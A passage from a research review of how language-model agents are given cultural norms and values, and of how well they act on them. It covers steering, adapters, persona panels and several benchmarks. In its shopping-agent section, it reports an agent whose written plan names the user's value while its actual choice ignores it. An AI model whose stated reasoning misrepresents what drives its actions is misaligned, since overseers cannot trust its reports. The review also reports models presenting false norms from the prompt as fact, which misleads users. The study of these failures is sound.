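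DISCA's success depends little on its more elaborate parts. Removing the refinement slightly improved the average result on all seven models. A plain average of the personas, combined with the same running average, did at least as well as the full method on six of the seven.

The running average contributes a lot, but it is a strange way to make moral decisions. After about 300 dilemmas, it determines 93% of each new decision, and it mixes dilemmas about age, sex, fitness and the number of lives. An agent that worked this way would decide a new dilemma largely according to its recent decisions on other dilemmas. The averaging helps in the test partly because the scoring rewards less extreme preferences.

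The team also gave DISCA the wrong country's profile. On two models where the method had reduced the distance by roughly .07 to .09, the wrong profile increased it by at most .003 on one and about .02 on the other. Most of the improvement therefore remained, so the panel's effect depended only modestly on the particular country.

On NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, DISCA raised one model's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.6%, about the same as averaging the personas. When the prompt already stated the relevant value or rule, the model did better without DISCA. If a developer knows the norm, telling the model seems to work better than using a panel of personas to infer it.

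### A separate adapter for each culture

Prompts leave the model unchanged. A developer can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, without changing the original weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for each of several cultures in CultureManager, a system described in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*.

CultureManager starts with a task, such as detecting offensive language in Arabic, and a few unlabelled examples. A language model writes search queries about the culture and the task, a search program collects and summarises web pages, and the language model turns the summaries into labelled training examples. CultureManager trains each adapter on about 1,000 of these. For each new text, a router prompts the model to identify its culture and attaches the matching adapter, or none if no culture fits.

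The separate adapters are meant to prevent interference between cultures. The "OK" hand sign means "fine" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey, so training examples from the two countries call for opposite judgments of the same gesture. If both sets adjust the same weights, learning one judgment can weaken the other.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of interference between cultures when they trained a model on World Values Survey (WVS) answers. Training on five cultures together gave lower F1 scores than training on each culture separately, except for Chinese culture. The Turkish score, for example, was 44.5 with combined training and 52.6 with separate training. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. But with a larger set of rewritten survey questions, combined training gave higher scores for three of the five cultures, so interference isn't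 inevitable and related examples from other cultures can help.

The next table gives CultureManager's average F1 score on two tasks for each culture. The prompt in the middle column is an instruction to consider the culture as an anthropologist would.

| Culture | Original model | Prompt | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 49.6 |
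| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 61.7 |

The adapters scored highest for every culture in the table, but only the Chinese result was far better than the result from a prompt. About half of the Chinese improvement came from detecting spam, which probably has little to do with Chinese norms. All ten tasks involve labelling texts, so the results don't show how an agent with one of these adapters would behave, for example towards a guest.

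The router chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. The choice was easy because the texts came from five cultures with different languages. Spanish-speaking users from Madrid and Mexico City would be harder to tell apart, and an assistant might wrongly apply the norms of the country whose language an immigrant was using.

### Steering the model's internal activity

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. Dang and colleagues find the change they need by comparing paired answers to the same dilemma. They feed the model the question about religious holidays with a secular answer attached, and then with a traditional answer. They record the activations each time, subtract one list from the other, and average the differences over many dilemmas:

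v = (1/n) × sum over all pairs of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here n is the number of pairs, a⁺ is the list of activations for the secular answer and a⁻ is the list for the traditional one. The result, v, is the steering vector. While the model works on a new question, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations h at four chosen layers:

new h = h + α × v

The scaling factor α sets the strength of the push. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the average difference between secular and traditional answers was (2, −1). With an α of 0.3, the program would add 0.6 to the first number and subtract 0.3 from the second. A negative α pushes the model towards traditional answers. Raising α above about 0.5 or 0.6 moved the models hardly any further across the map and made their text less fluent.

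Because the vector contains nothing about any particular country, Dang's team targeted a country by combining the vector with that country's written profile. They chose the α that brought the model closest to the country's position on a set of practice dilemmas, then measured the distance again on 300 new dilemmas. Each cell shows the distance before and after.

| Country | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
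|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.08 → 0.48 | 2.14 → 1.63 | 1.71 → 1.30 |
| India | 3.59 → 0.63 | 3.66 → 0.75 | 2.45 → 1.86 |
| Mexico | 3.81 → 0.59 | 3.90 → 1.60 | 2.65 → 2.05 |
| Vietnam | 2.97 → 0.30 | 3.05 → 1.67 | 1.80 → 1.14 |

The team's two versions of this combination brought the model significantly closer to the human position in 22 of 24 cases. Qwen came very close to the human position for all four countries, while Llama barely moved. But steering did not always improve on the profile. With the profile alone, Gemma's distance was 1.19 for Denmark and 1.18 for Vietnam, both smaller than in the table.

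Steering also lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test, in the worst case from 60.8% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 73.4% to 70.0% for Qwen.

These distances show that steering can move a model to a chosen point on the map. They are weaker evidence about a country's behaviour, because the team tuned α to reach that point. In a separate check, 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and some of the dilemmas. Their survey answers were significantly related to their choices for only six of the ten topics.

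Other tests of steering found smaller gains. On the driverless-car dilemmas, Dao-Sy and colleagues found that steering reduced the distance from human preferences by only about 5%. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, built vectors from the difference between one language and others, hoping that steering towards a language would also bring out knowledge of its culture. The best improvement for a single region was about 1.5 percentage points, and results for some regions got worse. The method also used the same Spanish vector for several Spanish-speaking countries, so it could not represent the differences between them.

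### Neurons and features

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that respond to a particular culture. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) fed four models texts from six cultures and recorded how often each neuron (a small computing unit in the model) became active. They selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on particular cultures. They then used Wikipedia articles to identify neurons that responded to a specific language and removed these from the selection, which left an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons.

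Switching off one culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting texts from that culture, but had little effect on their predictions for the other five. Switching off random neurons hardly changed the predictions. This shows that the models depend on the culture's neurons to process its texts, but not that activating them would make an agent behave like a member of the culture. Each culture in the study corresponds to one language, so the method couldn't distinguish Britain from the United States.

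Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. The team gave the models 4,334 statements about 22 countries and identified the features that were most informative about which country a statement described. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and a tea feature was active for 18 countries. Other features corresponded to Indian food and institutions or to sanctions on Russia.

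To steer a model towards a country, the team subtracted the other countries' average feature levels from that country's levels, then converted the difference into a vector. Two language models judged the resulting creative writing. On cultural faithfulness, steering with no mention of the country won 48% of comparisons against a prompt in which the user said "I am from" the country, and lost 24%. Combining steering with the prompt won 55% of comparisons against the prompt alone.

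Steering was compared with a weak prompt, one that mentioned the user's country. Wedgwood and colleagues found that this usually had less effect than asking the model to play someone from there. For Egypt, steering without the country's name won five of 25 comparisons and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost five.

These features are mostly about food, places, institutions and national identity. Turning them up can make a story mention less familiar dishes or customs, which the judges rewarded. It might add Iraqi details to Farid's conversation without making him less willing to accept the bottle.

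### Can one value be changed at a time?

Dang and colleagues made a separate vector for each of the map's two axes, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression. When they pushed a model along one axis, it also moved along the other. The ratio of unintended to intended movement was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the written profile lowered the ratios to between 0.53 and 0.74.

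In the human survey data, more secular countries also tend to place more emphasis on self-expression, with a correlation of .474, so the models may have learned a real association. But this correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variation between countries, so many countries are high on one axis without being equally high on the other. To represent one of those countries, a developer needs to move the model against the general tendency.

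Each axis also combines several values. The traditional end of the traditional–secular axis includes the importance of God, obedience in children, opposition to abortion, national pride and respect for authority. If a developer used this axis to make Farid more religious, Farid might also become more patriotic and more obedient to his superiors. The link between the axes could then change his trust in strangers or his willingness to sign a petition. In a CAB file, an author could raise the weight on observance and leave everything else unchanged.

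Detailed written personas allow more unusual combinations of traits. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), a model wrote a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of ten cultural traits, including religiosity, trust and national pride. A team of anthropologists reviewed a sample. When the model answered the survey questions as these personas, its positions covered a much wider area of the map than real countries do. Its positions on the two axes were also negatively correlated, whereas those of real countries are positively correlated.

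The link between the axes is therefore not fixed, so a developer can describe a devout captain who also trusts strangers and signs petitions. The test was fairly easy because the personas' descriptions covered most of the survey's topics. A value the description leaves out may still change along with the ones it mentions.

### What a developer can read, edit and check

A norm file's author can find the rule about alcohol, change its number and calculate the new score before running the program. None of the newer methods fully keeps this advantage.

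| Method | What a person can read | How to change one norm |
|---|---|---|
| Norm file | Every rule and weight | Edit one line |
| Country name in a prompt | Only the name | Add a sentence about the norm |
| Survey profile | Every stated value | Edit or add a sentence |
| Persona panel | Each persona and its score | Edit the personas |
| Adapter | The training examples, but not what the weights mean | Change the examples and retrain |
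| Steering vector | The paired answers, but not what the numbers mean | Make a new vector and look for side effects |
| Sparse features | An approximate label for each feature | Adjust a feature, if one matches the norm |

A written profile comes closest to a norm file. An Iraqi reader could check its statements, and a developer could add that Farid doesn't accept alcohol. But the profile shows only what the developer asked for. In Dang's study, the same profile moved Gemma much closer to Vietnam but had almost no effect on Qwen. A tester therefore has to run the model in many situations and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model or the profile's wording.

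The persona panel makes a decision partly traceable, because the program records each persona's score. A tester can see, for example, that the older persona changed the result. A tester can compare the agent's behaviour with and without an adapter or steering vector, but can't point to a rule that produced a particular refusal.

In return, the developer gets an agent that can handle situations nobody listed and, unlike the TNO host, can give responses no author wrote.

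## Does a language model act on the norms it knows?

When a visitor offers Farid the bottle, the program always includes the rule about alcohol in his score, though other terms in the sum can outweigh it.

A language model has no such sum. It can describe a custom correctly when asked, and then give advice that breaks it. Here, a model "knows" a norm if it answers correctly in at least one form of test. The question is whether it also uses the norm when it advises someone.

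### One norm, eight prompts

*The Culture Within* centres on CultureLens, a test containing 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries. Its norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work with a profile of each country. A language model extracted individual norms from the profiles and built a record around each.

One Indonesian record is based on the norm that people do not open a gift as soon as they receive it. In the scenario, which doesn't mention Indonesia, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The record also contains three optional sentences for the prompt. One names the country, one states the true norm, and one states a false norm, that people open gifts immediately. The two possible answers are to set the gift aside for later and to open it right away.

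About a third of the records also include a value. In one Thai record, a colleague has presented a plan full of errors. The value is that it is important to avoid offending others, and the norm is that people avoid criticising others directly.

The researchers tested three small and mid-sized models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B (the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights). Each model answered twice under each of eight conditions, once by choosing between the two answers and once in its own words. Two other language models then judged whether the free-form answers matched the documented norm. These judges agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time, and were usually stricter when they disagreed.

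| What the prompt adds to the scenario | Right choice, three models | Free answer matches: Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–78% | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 76–87% | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Value* | 82–94% | 64% | 61% | 75% |
| True norm | 86–98% | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| Country and value* | 85–96% | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Country and true norm | 93–98% | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country, value and true norm* | 95–99.5% | 93% | 92% | 98% |
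| Country and false norm | 29–44% | 18% | 16% | 43% |

\* Only the 3,495 records that state a value.

A "match" means agreement with the Cultural Atlas. If many Indonesian families now open presents right away, a model's answer that reflects this still does not count as a match.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Given only the country, the models choose the documented behaviour in 76–87% of multiple-choice questions but produce it in only 58–75% of free answers. *The Culture Within* concludes that models often recognise a norm without acting on it, so multiple-choice tests overstate how often they follow norms.

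Some of this gap comes from guessing, since a model that knew nothing would still choose correctly half the time. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random, and it chooses correctly in a share *a* of cases, then it knows the answer in a share 2*a* − 1. This rough correction gives 51% for Llama, 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen, compared with 58%, 63% and 75% in free answers, so the gap almost disappears.

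The gap between choosing an answer and writing one remains when the prompt states a value. With the same correction, Gemma scores 88% and Qwen 87% when choosing between two options, but their free answers match the value only 61% and 75% of the time. A value can rule out one of two options without specifying what to do. If avoiding offence matters, bluntly pointing out a colleague's errors is clearly the worse choice, but a model writing its own answer still has to produce an indirect way of raising them.

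Naming only the country has the opposite weakness, because it brings up a great deal of information, much of it irrelevant. The researchers read 60 answers that were only partly right when the prompt gave just the country. In 36 of them, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the behaviour in question. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, for example, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, but the documented norm is to spend free time with family. When the prompt added the value, Gemma put visiting family first.

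Stating the norm works best, but the models follow it much more reliably if the prompt also names the country. When told that people point with their chins, Gemma answered that the question was a trick and that people typically point with a finger. When told that people in Samoa do this, it recommended the chin. Outside the English-speaking countries, when a true norm differed from a model's usual answer, the models followed the norm in 61–67% of cases when the prompt didn't name the country and 88–92% when it did. Developers who write norms into a prompt should therefore say whose norms they are.

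### Taboos and thermometers

Two other studies find a gap between knowing and acting by asking about the same fact in different ways. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. The direct test is to ask a model whether one can give him such a hat. The indirect test hides the taboo in an innocent-looking request, such as one for a nice message to go with the hat.

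GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but broke it anyway in 68% of the English cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 63%. Across English, Chinese and Spanish, the two models' figures ranged from 49% to 76%. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-pro, gave an unsafe answer to 87% of the English trap questions. These rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary conversation, because the researchers kept only questions that worked as traps. The direct question also gives the model a strong hint by asking whether the gift is acceptable.

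*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses a simpler kind of convention, units of measurement. For instance, a user mentions buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac and later asks what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. The answer should be in Celsius. Because most countries have fixed units, a program can mark the answer without a judge.

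With one or two such clues, the models could name the user's country almost perfectly when asked, but they used the right units much less often. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap in the larger models. They had the information about the country and its units but needed a prompt to connect the two. The same instruction may help less with tasks that, unlike choosing a unit, require tact, such as responding to an awkward present or a colleague's bad plan.

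### When the prompt states a false norm

In the last condition of CultureLens, the prompt names a country and misstates one of its norms, for example by saying that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. Only 16–43% of free-form answers then match the documented norm, fewer than when the prompt gives no cultural information. Even on questions they had answered correctly when told only the country, Llama and Gemma kept to the right answer only about a quarter of the time, and Qwen about half.

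When the prompt gave only the country, Llama's answer was that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt included the false norm, its answer was that declining is impolite there.

Following the prompt is not always a mistake. A developer who writes a norm into a prompt wants the model to use it, and a sentence about opening gifts could describe this particular party. Qwen often interpreted the prompt this way. In an Egyptian case, it described the usual custom and then explained that the prompt had overridden it. The answers from Llama and Gemma are harder to defend. Llama repeated the false norm as a fact in 75% of its answers, and Gemma did so in 85%. Nearly all their answers presented the advice as the custom of the named country, so a user asking about Sweden would come away with a false belief about its customs.

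The researchers also changed how the prompt introduced the false norm, while keeping the norm's wording the same. The table shows how often the models still gave the documented answer.

| How the prompt presents the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| As a plain statement | 18% | 15% | 48% |
| As something the user heard from someone | 30.5% | 45% | 86% |
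| As a plain statement, before the country | 39% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Followed by the user's doubt that it is right | 43% | 59.5% | 91% |

It is sensible to give less weight to hearsay than to a guidebook, but a user can easily type the line citing a guidebook, and that line removes Qwen's whole advantage over the smaller models. The effect of order is harder to justify, since moving a sentence does not make it any less true. An assistant that looks up customs on the web before answering is especially vulnerable, because whatever it finds comes with a source.

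A hand-built agent also acts on any error in its culture file, but a visitor can't add an error by telling Farid a false norm, because the visitor's words and the file are separate kinds of data. In the free-answer tests, the language models received the scenario, the country and the norm together in one user message, so the tests don't show whether a model would be more likely to keep following a norm that a user contradicts if the norm were in a developer's separate instructions.

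### Where the stated norm takes over

A wrong answer could mean that the model had never learned the custom or that the false norm overrode what it had learned. The researchers examined the models' internals to find out which.

They first compared each model's internal activity just before it began to answer, with and without the country in the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States changed the activity less than naming any of the other 74 countries. Without a country in the prompt, a model is therefore already close to the state it would be in for an American scene. Naming a country improved the answers more when it changed the activity more, with correlations between .49 and .65. Consistent with this, answers given without a country in the prompt matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22–26 points more often than those of the rest. In a sample of wrong answers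 about other countries, the models recommended being punctual, using first names and giving everyone's opinion equal weight regardless of age.

The researchers next looked for where in the model the false norm takes effect. A language model uses attention to carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers left the false norm in the prompt but blocked attention from carrying information from it to the answer, either in every layer of the model or in only a few.

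| Attention to the false norm | Llama, documented answer | Gemma, documented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 18% | 14% |
| Blocked in a few middle layers | 47% | 59% |
| Blocked in a few later layers | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Blocked in every layer | 58% | 66.5% |
| (No norm in the prompt) | 59% | 68% |

The middle layers in the table are layers 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama and 18 to 23 of 48 in Gemma. Blocking the norm there has most of the effect of blocking it in every layer. Blocking it in later layers does almost nothing, because the information has already reached the answer. Qwen's design doesn't allow this kind of blocking, so the researchers overwrote the norm's internal activity instead. This raised the share of documented answers from 47% to 76.5% when done early, but only to 54.5% when done later.

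The models retained the correct answer. Blocking the norm in every layer raised Llama's success from 25.5% to 89% on questions it could answer from the country alone, but only from 7% to 14% on questions it could not. Gemma showed the same pattern.

Part of this result is unsurprising, since a model that can't read a sentence is in nearly the same position as one that never received it. The more informative finding is that true norms enter at the same depth as false ones. Llama and Gemma showed only a faint sign of registering a conflict between the stated norm and the country, and this sign barely predicted the answer. In Qwen the sign was stronger and predicted the answer fairly well, which may be why Qwen resisted the stated norm more often. A larger model might check stated norms better than Qwen, but the study did not include one.

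### Training a model to hold its ground

Teaching a model more about each country should not help much if the false norm overrides knowledge the model already has, and in this case it made things worse. Training the three models on correct answers to prompts that gave only the country improved their results on such prompts by 4.5 to 12 points, but their documented answers under a false norm fell to between 4% and 15%.

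A second round of training added prompts with values, true norms and false norms. When a prompt contained a false norm, the example answer began by correcting it. The share of documented answers under a false norm rose to 85–93%. The rise was just as large for eight countries left out of the training, so the models had learned a way of handling stated norms, not just more facts about particular places.

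The training had two drawbacks. The models became more likely to reject true norms, and their success with these fell by 5 to 7 points. They also more often went against people's wishes. In some prompts, someone in the scene makes an unusual request, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. The models recommended doing as the person asked in 75–84% of cases before the training, but in only 21–36% afterwards.

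Adding examples of such requests to Llama's training brought this figure to 100% and left its resistance to false norms about a country at 82–83%. But when the prompt stated a false norm without naming a country, resistance fell from 80% to 67%. All the requests in this test were genuine and similarly worded, so it is unclear how the model would respond to a false claim disguised as a request. He and colleagues found a related problem with taboos. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on trap questions, its unsafe answers fell from 67.5% to 22%, but it became worse at judging which gifts and actions were acceptable.

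### Reading the norm from a person's behaviour

In all these tests, the prompt contains either the norm or a clue to the person's country. People asking for advice often give neither, and they don't all follow the customs of the place they come from. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out someone's norms from how that person behaved in earlier conversations.

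The test uses 60 fictional people from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). Each person is randomly assigned to accept or reject each value of their culture, and these values determine which norms the person follows. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions depends on respect for authority and on politeness. Someone who holds both values follows the norm, and someone who holds neither avoids it. Someone who holds only one is neutral, and the test excludes the norm for that person.

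For each person, a language model then wrote 18 conversations that show these norms without naming the culture. The five tested models next answered 52 real health questions as if each person had asked them. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also checked all the replies against a list with one item for each norm the person follows or avoids. It scored highest when the conversations were the models' only information about the person. The table shows the share of items that GPT-5.2's own replies satisfied.

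| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Norms the person follows | Norms the person avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 52% |
| Conversations and an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10% | 52.5% |
| A list of the person's norms | 22% | 51% |

The benchmark combines the two columns into a competence score from 0 to 1, which is low if either column is low. GPT-5.2 scored .115 with the conversations and .309 with the list of norms.

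The model gets far better results for people who reject their culture's norms, but its results for them are almost the same when it knows nothing about them. Its standard advice doesn't involve elders in a medical decision, for example, so it happens to suit a person who wouldn't want them involved. The conversations improved its results by only three points for norms that people follow and about four for those they avoid. The advice fitted people worse the more of their culture's norms they followed. Afghan personas had the lowest average competence score across the models, at .088.

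The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the automated checker agreed with two human annotators only 62% and 64% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. The lists are also hard to satisfy in full. An average Chinese persona has about 16 items, and a doctor might leave out many of them in a sensible answer about a rash.

A list of norms may have helped much less here than a stated norm did in CultureLens because the tasks differ. The Indonesian norm is almost enough to answer the question about the present. In the health test, the model has to decide which of a person's many norms are relevant and then change its medical advice to fit them. An agent like Farid would face the second kind of task in most of his meetings.

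## Does an assigned culture last through conversations and tasks?

A language model playing Farid could refuse the bottle in its first reply and accept it an hour later, after a long talk about something else. A test that collects a single answer can't detect such a change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) followed 1,238 simulated people through 3,895 conversations to see how often their values changed. The values rarely changed, but roughly half to two-thirds of the simulated people, depending on the model, never expressed their assigned values.

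### Survey respondents in conversation

The researchers based each simulated person on a real respondent to the World Values Survey. The prompt contains a short biography, with details such as age, country, religion, education and job, and a description of the person's values. The researchers worked out these values from the respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They used three levels for each axis, so a persona could be traditional on one axis and in the middle of the other. The program also gave each persona a random conversational style, which could be more or less persuasive and more or less open to other views.

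The program paired personas with similar work but different cultural backgrounds. Farm workers, for example, discussed limits on irrigation during a drought, and students discussed the cost of university. Before each reply, the model estimated the other persona's values, chose whether to defend or adapt its own position, and considered whether its persona's values should change. After each conversation, a model summarised the arguments, any change of position and the likely effect on each persona's values. The program added this summary to the persona's later prompts as a memory. The personas had about six conversations each, on 15 topics in all.

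Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged which values each persona expressed in its first two conversations and in its whole history. Under the strict rule, a persona with traditional values counted as faithful only if the judge rated it as leaning traditional or strongly traditional. The lenient rule also accepted a rating of "balanced". A persona counted as having drifted if its position over the whole history differed from its position in the first two conversations.

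| Model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Faithful at the start (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody asked the real respondents to hold these conversations, so there is also no human baseline. A real farmer with traditional values might also discuss irrigation without sounding traditional. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that 47 people and ten models declared with the values behind their choices in specific situations, and found only a weak match in both groups.

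A persuasive style was the strongest predictor that a model would be unfaithful to its persona, multiplying the odds by about 3.3 for Gemini and Gemma and by 5 for GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that a model told to persuade uses arguments that generally work, even if its persona wouldn't make them. Designers of negotiating characters such as Farid therefore have a particular reason to check whether the model's arguments fit the character.

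The biographies may also have interfered with the values. When the researchers gave 82 personas their values but no demographic details, strict faithfulness was 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Perhaps the models relied on associations with a country or religion, so they portrayed a secular person from a religious country as religious. But the researchers compared these 82 personas with the full sample, which had a different mix of values. A fairer comparison would have used the same 82 personas with and without their biographies.

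The errors also changed the overall spread of values. The table compares the assigned values with the judge's ratings of each persona's whole history.

| Values | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Balanced on both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Most of this distortion must date from the first conversations, because so few personas drifted. The models weren't simply returning to their default values, because GPT-4o's survey answers without an assigned culture are close to Finland's, at the opposite corner of the map from traditional and survival values. The topics may be partly responsible, since it is hard to discuss crop prices, unemployment benefits or the retirement age without mentioning economic security, which the judge's instructions list as a survival value. Some rare combinations, such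 as secular and survival values, also became more common. A social scientist who used these personas to predict a society's reaction to a new policy would be studying a population with far fewer moderates than the real one.

### Why so few personas drifted

The experiment made drift unlikely. The program repeated the persona's values in the prompt for every reply and told the model that values are "deeply ingrained" and take time to change. The judge also rated the first two conversations and the whole history in the same answer, which probably made the two ratings more alike. The ratings also covered some of the same material, since the first two conversations made up about a third of the history on average.

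Other experiments have found more drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several, including one in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One explanation is that the instruction loses influence as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier finding that encouraging agents to debate made their personas less stable. A developer who states a culture only once, at the start of a long conversation, therefore shouldn't expect drift as low as 2–7%. Repeating the instruction before each reply is an easy precaution.

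Memory can also improve an agent's behaviour. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, small models talked to characters from five countries, who granted a request only if the model followed local norms that nobody had explained. After each conversation, the model received a score from −1 to 1 and wrote down the norms it thought it had learned. The average score of Gemma4-E4B, the best of these models, rose from 0.21 in the first round to 0.35 in the fifth, still far from the maximum. Its notes also raised its score by 0.12 in new situations.

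### Local conventions in office work

An agent that carries out a task has to turn its culture into actions. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and eight cultural settings, counting the United States and Britain separately. The researchers and their annotators built the tasks for each setting instead of translating them from English. Each task has a fictional user with a job and a location, and a simulated computer containing spreadsheets, emails, calendars and other files.

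In one French task, Amélie, an administrator in Lyon, wants to check a care worker's expense claim. The agent has to find the agreed mileage rate, multiply €0.38 by 112 kilometres, approve the claim in a spreadsheet and email the amount to the treasurer. The email must use a decimal comma (42,56), so an agent that writes 42.56 fails even though its arithmetic is right. Other cultural details include currencies, the order of day and month, and local organisations and rules.

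When the agent finishes, a program checks the required files, and another language model judges any open-ended notes or emails. A task counts as a success in the main score only if the result is correct and the agent left every unrelated file unchanged.

| Model | Correct result | Correct, nothing else changed | US English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 49.2% | 58.4% | 46.2% | 38.6% |
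| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 48.8% | 57.4% | 47.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 58.5% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 38.6% | 44.7% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5% | 10.8% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

The last three columns use the main score.

Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed attempts and found that most failures had nothing to do with culture. The most common problem was editing a file with a name similar to the right one (24.6%). Agents also reread files without acting (19.1%), used system commands that changed too much (17.8%) and stopped before finishing (13.7%). Using the wrong country's conventions accounted for 15.2% of failures overall, 6.8% in English and 21.4% in the other languages.

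Wrong conventions could explain much of the difference between languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 42% of the English tasks and 54% of the others. If its failures followed the overall pattern, wrong conventions caused it to fail about three in every 100 English tasks and 11 to 12 in every 100 others. That would account for nearly nine points of an 11-point gap. The estimate is rough, because the 400 failures came from all the models and the tasks in different languages may not be equally hard.

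The agents usually understood the instruction but wrote the answer using another country's conventions. In an Italian task, for example, an agent found the correct balance for a reminder letter but didn't write it in the Italian form, 1.250,50. These models have seen decimal commas, so their difficulty is in applying the convention. Number formatting is also one of the easiest parts of a culture to get right, since it doesn't depend on tact or values.

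### A value and a discount badge

Shopping gives agents more opportunity to act on values. For *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a restaurant guide and a flight-booking site. They gave four web agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or choosing a café to work in. In some runs, they told the agent in the prompt that the user, Sarah, held a value such as tradition, frugality or universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In others, they gave it a concrete preference, such as vegan food, or no value or preference at all. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs.

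The stated value often changed what the agents clicked and bought. Agents told about universalism tended to choose organic products, and those told about tradition looked for family-owned businesses. Agents with the same value also followed more similar sequences of actions than agents with different values. Agents with no stated value favoured cheap and highly rated products, and all the milk and headphones they chose were among the cheapest 40% of the options.

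Six of the tasks included badges for discounts, bestsellers or popular choices, and these could override the stated value. Agents with frugality as their value consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when similar ones without a badge cost less. Tasks with badges also took fewer steps. GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps with badges and 5.9 without, and Claude averaged 3.4 and 6.4. Runs that fitted the stated value tended to be longer than those that went against it, perhaps because the agent had compared more options.

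Sometimes an agent made a suitable plan and then ignored it. One agent was asked to find a café for someone who values tradition, and planned to look for a family-owned or long-established one. It then searched for coffee shops, filtered for more than four stars and chose the first result. Someone who read only its written reasoning might have concluded that the value was guiding its choice.

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks in which two values conflict. They found that a model can favour different values when it acts as an agent than when it answers multiple-choice questions. Changing only the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, moved conformity from seventh to second among Claude's priorities.

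Dong's team then tried to make three models rank five moral values in a particular order. With an instruction in the prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 values in the right place, hardly better than the one expected from a random order. Building the instruction into the harness as a "skill" raised the average to 3.7. That figure uses the best harness for each model, so a developer who had to pick one in advance might do worse.

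These values aren't specific to any country, but a developer who assigns a culture by describing its values would face the same problems. For example, a virtual shopper assigned a culture that prizes family businesses might still buy the product with the most prominent badge.

### Citizens and red tape

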